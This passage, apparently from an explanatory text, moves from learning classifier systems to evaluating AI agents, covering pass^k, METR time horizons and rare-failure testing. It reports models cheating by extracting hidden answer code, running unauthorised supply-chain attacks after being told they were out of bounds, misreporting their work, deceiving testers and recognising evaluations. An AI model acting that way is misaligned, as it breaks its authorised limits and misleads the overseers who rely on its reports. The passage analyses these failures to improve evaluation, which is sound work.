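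Kovacs showed that overgeneral rules can also do well in XCS if rewards are less predictable in some states than in others. Suppose an action earns 0 or 20 at random in a noisy state and always earns 6 in a calm one. A rule for the noisy state alone correctly predicts the average of 10, but it is wrong by 10 every time. A rule that covers both states, and applies equally often in each, predicts 8 and is wrong by only 6 on average, so XCS rates it as more accurate. If the general rule gets more than half the weight, the prediction for this action in the noisy state falls below 9. If another action there always earns 9, XCS will choose it and lose 1 on average.

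Long sequences of actions are also difficult for XCS because it passes credit back one step at a time. In *XCS with Eligibility Traces*, Drugowitsch and Barry proposed updating the predictions for several earlier steps at once to speed this up.

Sharing rewards is another way to deal with strong overgenerals, besides using accuracy. Wilson's earlier and simpler system, ZCS, divides each reward between all the rules that proposed the action. If five rules share a reward of 10, each gets 2, which is less than a rule gets from an unshared reward of 3. As more rules crowd into the good states, each gains less from being used there. Drugowitsch points out that Kovacs's analysis left out this kind of sharing, and that Larry Bull and Jacob Hurst found it can lead to optimal performance with strengths alone. Bull adds that he and Hurst showed this on well-known test problems, and that ZCS seems particularly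 sensitive to some of its settings.

An even older system, LS-1, scores each complete list of rules instead of comparing individual rules. The score depends on how well the list performs a set of tasks, so each list is judged in the states it leads to. Grefenstette (1988), in *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms*, notes that LS-1 therefore has no direct way to learn which rules in a good list are useful. His own system, RUDI, scores complete lists to decide which to breed from, and also keeps a strength for each rule in them.

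## Evaluating deployed agents

People mostly choose between AI agents by their average scores, much as a classifier system chooses between rules by their strengths. An agent here is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. It is a policy because it responds to each state (the task, the files it has opened and the results of its earlier steps) with an action. Nobody can list all the states it might reach, so nobody can solve the dynamic programme or work out the best possible score.

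An agent's average score has this form:

average score = sum over tasks of [weight of the task × share of runs that succeed]

To evaluate an agent, someone has to choose the tasks, decide how much each one counts and how many times to run the agent on it, and define success. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, and its designers make these choices in advance. In a log of real use, the users choose the tasks, and each kind of task counts in proportion to how often they sent it.

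### Agents that get different tasks

Suppose a software company uses two agents. Its staff send agent A mostly small fixes. They trust agent B more, so they send it most of the large projects. After 1,000 tasks each, the log looks like this:

| Type of task | Agent A succeeded in | Agent B succeeded in |
|---|---|---|
| Small fixes | 810 of 900 (90%) | 190 of 200 (95%) |
| Large projects | 30 of 100 (30%) | 400 of 800 (50%) |
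| All tasks | 840 of 1,000 (84%) | 590 of 1,000 (59%) |

Agent B is better at both types of task, but A's average is 25 points higher because of good-state bias. A's record comes mostly from tasks on which either agent would do well.

We can match the tasks by applying both agents' success rates to the same mix. If half the tasks are small fixes and half are large projects, A succeeds 60 per cent of the time and B 72.5 per cent. B leads on both types, so it would lead for any other mix too.

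If the company went by the raw averages, it would complete fewer tasks. The two agents together completed 71.5 per cent of the 2,000 tasks. A would have completed about 63 per cent of them on its own, and B about 75 per cent. With all the tasks assigned to A, its average would have dropped from 84 to about 63 per cent, and the staff might have concluded that A had got worse.

Matching by type works only if the tasks within a type are comparable. If the staff give B the hardest of the large projects, its 50 per cent is still too low, and reweighting the log can't correct this unless somebody recorded how hard each project was. Random assignment avoids the problem. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a note from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes a pilot in which people spent eight hours of active time making a training script run faster. METR randomly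 assigned each person one of two Anthropic models. People with the newer one, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes this comparison fair, but the pilot covered only one task.

Matching doesn't produce a single winner if each agent is better at something. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of capabilities. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the full index but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A customer who needs an agent for software engineering should therefore go by the software engineering scores, not the overall ranking.

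Published comparisons sometimes score agents on different sets of tasks. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points more than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard left out nine on which a fallback model had replaced Fable. If Astra averaged about 50 out of 100, those nine tasks could account for at most 4 points of its lead.

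The mix of tasks can also change over time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. The rate varied widely by type of work. It was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs, 35 per cent for launching them and 25 per cent for writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on these figures, includes OpenAI's warning that staff may have given agents a different mix of tasks as the models improved.

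Such a shift could be large enough to matter. If agents only monitored training runs and wrote serving code, and monitoring grew from a fifth to half of their tasks, their average would rise from 36 to 52 per cent without any improvement at either task. Staff who trust the agents more may instead give them harder work, in which case the reported rise is smaller than the real improvement.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

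Even when agents are tested on the same tasks, their average success rate may not show how failures are spread across those tasks. One agent might succeed 90 per cent of the time on every task, while another always succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and always fails on the rest. If we pick a task at random and run each agent on it eight times independently, the chances are as follows.

| | 90% on every task | Always on 90% of tasks, never on the rest |
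|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| All eight runs succeed | 43% | 90% |
| At least one run succeeds | more than 99.99% | 90% |

A firm that can easily check results should prefer the first agent, because a second attempt raises its success rate to 99 per cent. The second agent is better for unchecked work if the firm knows which tasks the agent fails on and can give them to someone else. If the firm doesn't know which tasks those are, the same clients will get bad results every time.

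Two measures separate these cases. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. The other, pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed, and comes from τ-bench, a benchmark that Yao and colleagues published in 2024. With n runs of a task and c successes, evaluators estimate it as

pass^k = (number of ways to pick k of the c successes) / (number of ways to pick k of the n runs)

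*AgentWorld* (2026), which proposes a way to test agents that look up information, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten runs of a task. There are 45 ways to pick eight runs from ten, and only one contains no failure, so pass^8, the chance that eight runs picked at random from the ten all succeed, is 2.2 per cent. Evaluators then average pass^8 over tasks.

*AgentWorld* interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row will be satisfied, but ten runs of a single task are too few to estimate that chance precisely. If the agent's true success rate is 80 per cent, the chance is 0.8^8, or about 17 per cent. The formula gives 17 per cent on average over many sets of ten runs, but any one set can only give 0, 2.2, 20 or 100 per cent. An evaluator who wants pass^8 for individual tasks therefore needs many more than ten runs of each.

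In recent results, some agents fail repeatedly on the same tasks. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on analytical work that requires them to decide whether to go ahead, divert or stop, and gives them three attempts at each task. On the tasks that call for diverting, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero, meaning they got no task right on all three attempts. The best agent reached 11 per cent. On the tasks that call for stopping, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3, so on each one it either succeeded every time or failed every time. GLM-5.3-Flash was less reliable at stopping than at going ahead, and Claude Sonnet 5 showed the opposite pattern.

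The newest large model with a published figure is GPT-6.2 Astra. IBTimes UK cites OpenAI's claim that on AA-AnalystAgent, a test on real spreadsheets and reports, the model answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly on all five attempts. A customer would also want to know its average over all attempts, which could be anywhere from 62.5 per cent, if it failed every attempt at the remaining questions, to 92.5 per cent, if it failed only one attempt at each.

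Agents can also be inconsistent when they succeed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore measures whether an agent keeps succeeding, takes similar actions in a similar order, and uses similar amounts of computing resources each time. An agent that reaches the right answer through different steps every time is harder to audit and may fail in different ways.

### Time horizons

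An agent's success rate also depends on how long its tasks are. METR uses this to put different models on one scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to estimate it:

1. Pay skilled professionals to attempt each task, and average the times of those who succeed.
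2. Run the agent six times on each task. There are more than a hundred, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
3. Fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. Find the lengths at which the curve crosses 50 and 80 per cent.

An agent's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum comments, quotes METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. If we extend the curve through these two points, it reaches 99% at about half a minute. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. The published chart therefore doesn't show how long a task can be when the agent must almost always be right.

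The 50% horizon is an average across tasks, so an agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of that length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had a 50% chance of success, it would have succeeded six times out of six on fewer than 2% of tasks.

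The estimates also depend on which tasks METR includes and how it fits the curve. When METR (2026) changed its task suite in January, GPT-5's 50% horizon rose by 55 per cent, and the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35 and 57 per cent. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in the curve fitting had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20 per cent.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty for AI hardly changes across tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

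Success itself can be hard to define. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated 50% horizon depends on how one scores such runs:

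| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR considers none of these numbers robust. Leaving out the cheating runs removes all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative ones for a model this capable, so it is not a neutral compromise. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

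The problem affects more than one model. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because the suite has too few tasks of that length. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR's staff scored new AI evaluations that the models had designed and found none of them useful.

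Tasks in real workplaces are often less clear-cut than METR's. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's chart with data from inside two AI companies. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is about four hours on METR's tasks. For real tasks, Naam estimates that models have an 80% horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

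The models and the tasks both differ, so the gap doesn't measure how far METR overstates any particular model. Naam also raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Part of the gap arises because METR times professionals who are new to each task and may need up to ten times as long as someone who knows the project. But even a tenfold difference would only reduce four hours to 24 minutes, still longer than either company's figure.

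### Searching for rare failures

Longer tasks and more runs do little to reveal failures that occur once in 100,000 cases. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, showed that random testing can miss such failures entirely, sometimes even when it uses as much computation as training did. They proposed to search for failures as follows:

1. Collect failures of earlier or weaker versions of the agent, which fail more often.
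2. Train a program on them to predict which starting situations lead to failure.
3. Test the finished agent mostly in situations where the predicted risk is high.
4. Weight the results by how often each situation would occur under random testing.

The last step applies importance weighting to situations instead of actions. In simulations of a humanoid robot and of driving, the method found failures and estimated their frequency several orders of magnitude faster than random testing, taking minutes to hours instead of days.

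Suppose an agent fails in one in every 100,000 situations, and all its failures belong to a risky group that makes up 1 per cent of situations. Random testing takes 100,000 trials on average to find a failure. Within the risky group, one trial in 1,000 fails, so an evaluator who draws half the trials from that group needs only 2,000 on average. The group then gets 50 times its normal share of trials, so each failure counts as one fiftieth when estimating the overall failure rate. One failure in 2,000 trials therefore gives the correct estimate of one in 100,000.

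The other 1,000 trials cover the remaining 99 per cent of situations. If none of them fails, the 3/n bound limits the failure rate there to 0.3 per cent, 300 times the agent's actual rate. The search therefore depends on predicting accurately where failures lie. An agent may fail in ways that its weaker versions never did, and KataGo's losses to new kinds of ring attack show that fixing known failures can leave similar ones in place.

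Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a method of forecasting language model failures that are too rare to appear in a test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* starts from a query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model responds to it with a particular unwanted behaviour. Even a tiny chance can be measured, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible response. Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of queries grows predictably with the size of the set, so they could extrapolate from a small test to a much larger number of queries.

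Suppose the highest probability of any query producing the behaviour is one in a million among 100 test queries and one in 100,000 among 1,000. If that probability keeps rising tenfold with each tenfold increase in queries, a million queries will include one that produces the behaviour one time in 100. Sending each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly not have revealed the behaviour.

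The actual method fits a curve to the highest few probabilities. Its forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as the test contained, and for behaviours including helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and seeking power. The extrapolation assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers did, so it doesn't cover users who deliberately look for queries that make the model misbehave, or a new group of users with different needs.

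Evaluators can also construct severe situations. The UK's AI Security Institute placed OpenAI's models in simulated cybersecurity work and recorded whether they attacked the software supply chain without permission, for example by slipping malicious code into open-source software. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which was given a smaller set of tests. In some runs, Astra went on attacking after being told explicitly that anything not listed was out of bounds.

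These percentages don't estimate how often the model would do this in ordinary use. The institute chose the situations, ran the tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and noted that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. The large gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative. It is evidence that the newer model was more inclined to overstep its instructions, which an average over ordinary tasks might not have revealed.

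### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. The model was supposed to be better than GPT-6 Astra, and *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) mentions expectations of a major improvement in handling tasks without human help. OpenAI made the decision because of how the model behaved while it worked.

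*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, but doesn't name them. The press accounts give no failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how large the difference was.

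Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI had made progress against "model laziness", a tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. In deciding to pause the release, OpenAI had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

A success rate can favour an agent that exceeds its permissions over one that gives up. Suppose an agent gives up on ten of every hundred tasks, and a more persistent version finishes eight of those ten properly and the other two by using a password it had no permission to use. If the score counts only finished tasks, it rises from 90 to 100 per cent. The two unauthorised acts lower the score only if the definition of success excludes them and somebody checks how the agent did the work. Even then, the persistent version scores 98 per cent and still ranks higher, unless the evaluator counts an unauthorised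 act as worse than an unfinished task.

OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes the system card, OpenAI's own account of its tests. The system card describes the model as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as people intend, but more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. Incomplete reporting had also been one of the objections to GPT-6.1 Astra.

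The card also mentions more signs of evaluation awareness, meaning that the model recognises when someone is testing it. This weakens the evidence from all the other tests. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, being in a test is part of the state, and ordinary testing cannot show what the model does in states where it believes its actions have real consequences.

Early reactions also differed from what the benchmarks suggested. thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra as mostly negative because the model often misjudges what the user wants, even though it solves extremely hard problems. This is one blogger's impression of other people's comments, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also acknowledged that the company had more work to do to make the models pleasant to work with.

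### What averages are good for

Averages remain useful, partly because they need much less data than results for each type of task. If an agent succeeds on 90 per cent of 600 independent tasks, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 2.4 points either way. If the same tasks are split evenly into 20 types, each type has only 30 tasks and a margin of about 11 points. Most apparent differences between types would be noise, and an evaluator who picked the highest-scoring agent for each type would often pick one that scored highest by luck.

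Running a standard set of tasks also takes fairly little effort. METR needs about 1,000 runs and one to two weeks to estimate a time horizon. Because every model attempts the same tasks, the results can be compared more directly than logs from different users.

A good average on one set of tasks often predicts a good average on another. According to Naam, among the models METR has tested, the 80% time horizon doubles with about every five points on Epoch's index. METR couldn't get a robust horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. It also inferred that the model could not fully automate AI research. For such broad questions, a collection of averages may be the best evidence available.

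Average scores are much less reliable for deciding whether an agent can do a particular job than for ranking agents. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its index. The index may well have ranked the models correctly, but a ranking doesn't show whether the best model is good enough.

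### Planning an evaluation for a particular use

Suppose a company wants an agent to process invoices and can afford 2,000 trials. Routine invoices make up 95 per cent of the work, disputed ones 4.5 per cent and attempted frauds 0.5 per cent. If it samples in proportion to use, it tests only ten frauds. An agent that misses one fraud in five would still have about an 11 per cent chance of catching all ten. The company can instead test more of the rare cases on purpose:

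| Type of invoice | Share of use | Trials in proportion to use | Trials chosen deliberately | Success rate found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 95% | 1,900 | 900 | 98% |
| Disputed | 4.5% | 90 | 500 | 90% |
| Attempted fraud | 0.5% | 10 | 600 | 80% |

The plain average of the deliberately chosen trials is 90.6 per cent, which describes neither ordinary use nor the agent's handling of fraud. The average weighted by the shares of use is 97.6 per cent. The company should record that figure with the three separate rates and the number of trials behind each. To compare a second agent, it should run that agent several times on each of the same invoices, so that neither agent benefits from an easier set.

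The separate rates suggest a better arrangement than accepting or rejecting the agent outright. The company could let the agent handle routine invoices and have a person review anything that looks like fraud. The company would then have to test whether the agent, or some other check, can recognise those cases, because the reviewer will never see a fraud that looks routine.

The company should also record what the trials left out. If none of the invoices were in a foreign currency, the 97.6 per cent doesn't apply to such invoices, and the company should list them as untested. It should do the same for conduct. If the trials checked only whether the agent paid the right amount, they don't show whether it opened files it had no permission to read.

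An agent should be evaluated again when its use changes, even if the agent hasn't changed. If criminals learn that the agent is easy to fool, attempted frauds could rise from 0.5 to 5 per cent of invoices while routine invoices fall to 90.5 per cent. If the agent's success rate on each type of invoice stays the same, its average falls by less than one point, to 96.7 per cent, but the number of frauds it misses in every 10,000 invoices rises from 10 to 100. The criminals may also invent frauds unlike any of the 600 in the test, in which case the 80 per cent success rate on frauds no longer holds and the company needs new trials to measure the new rate.
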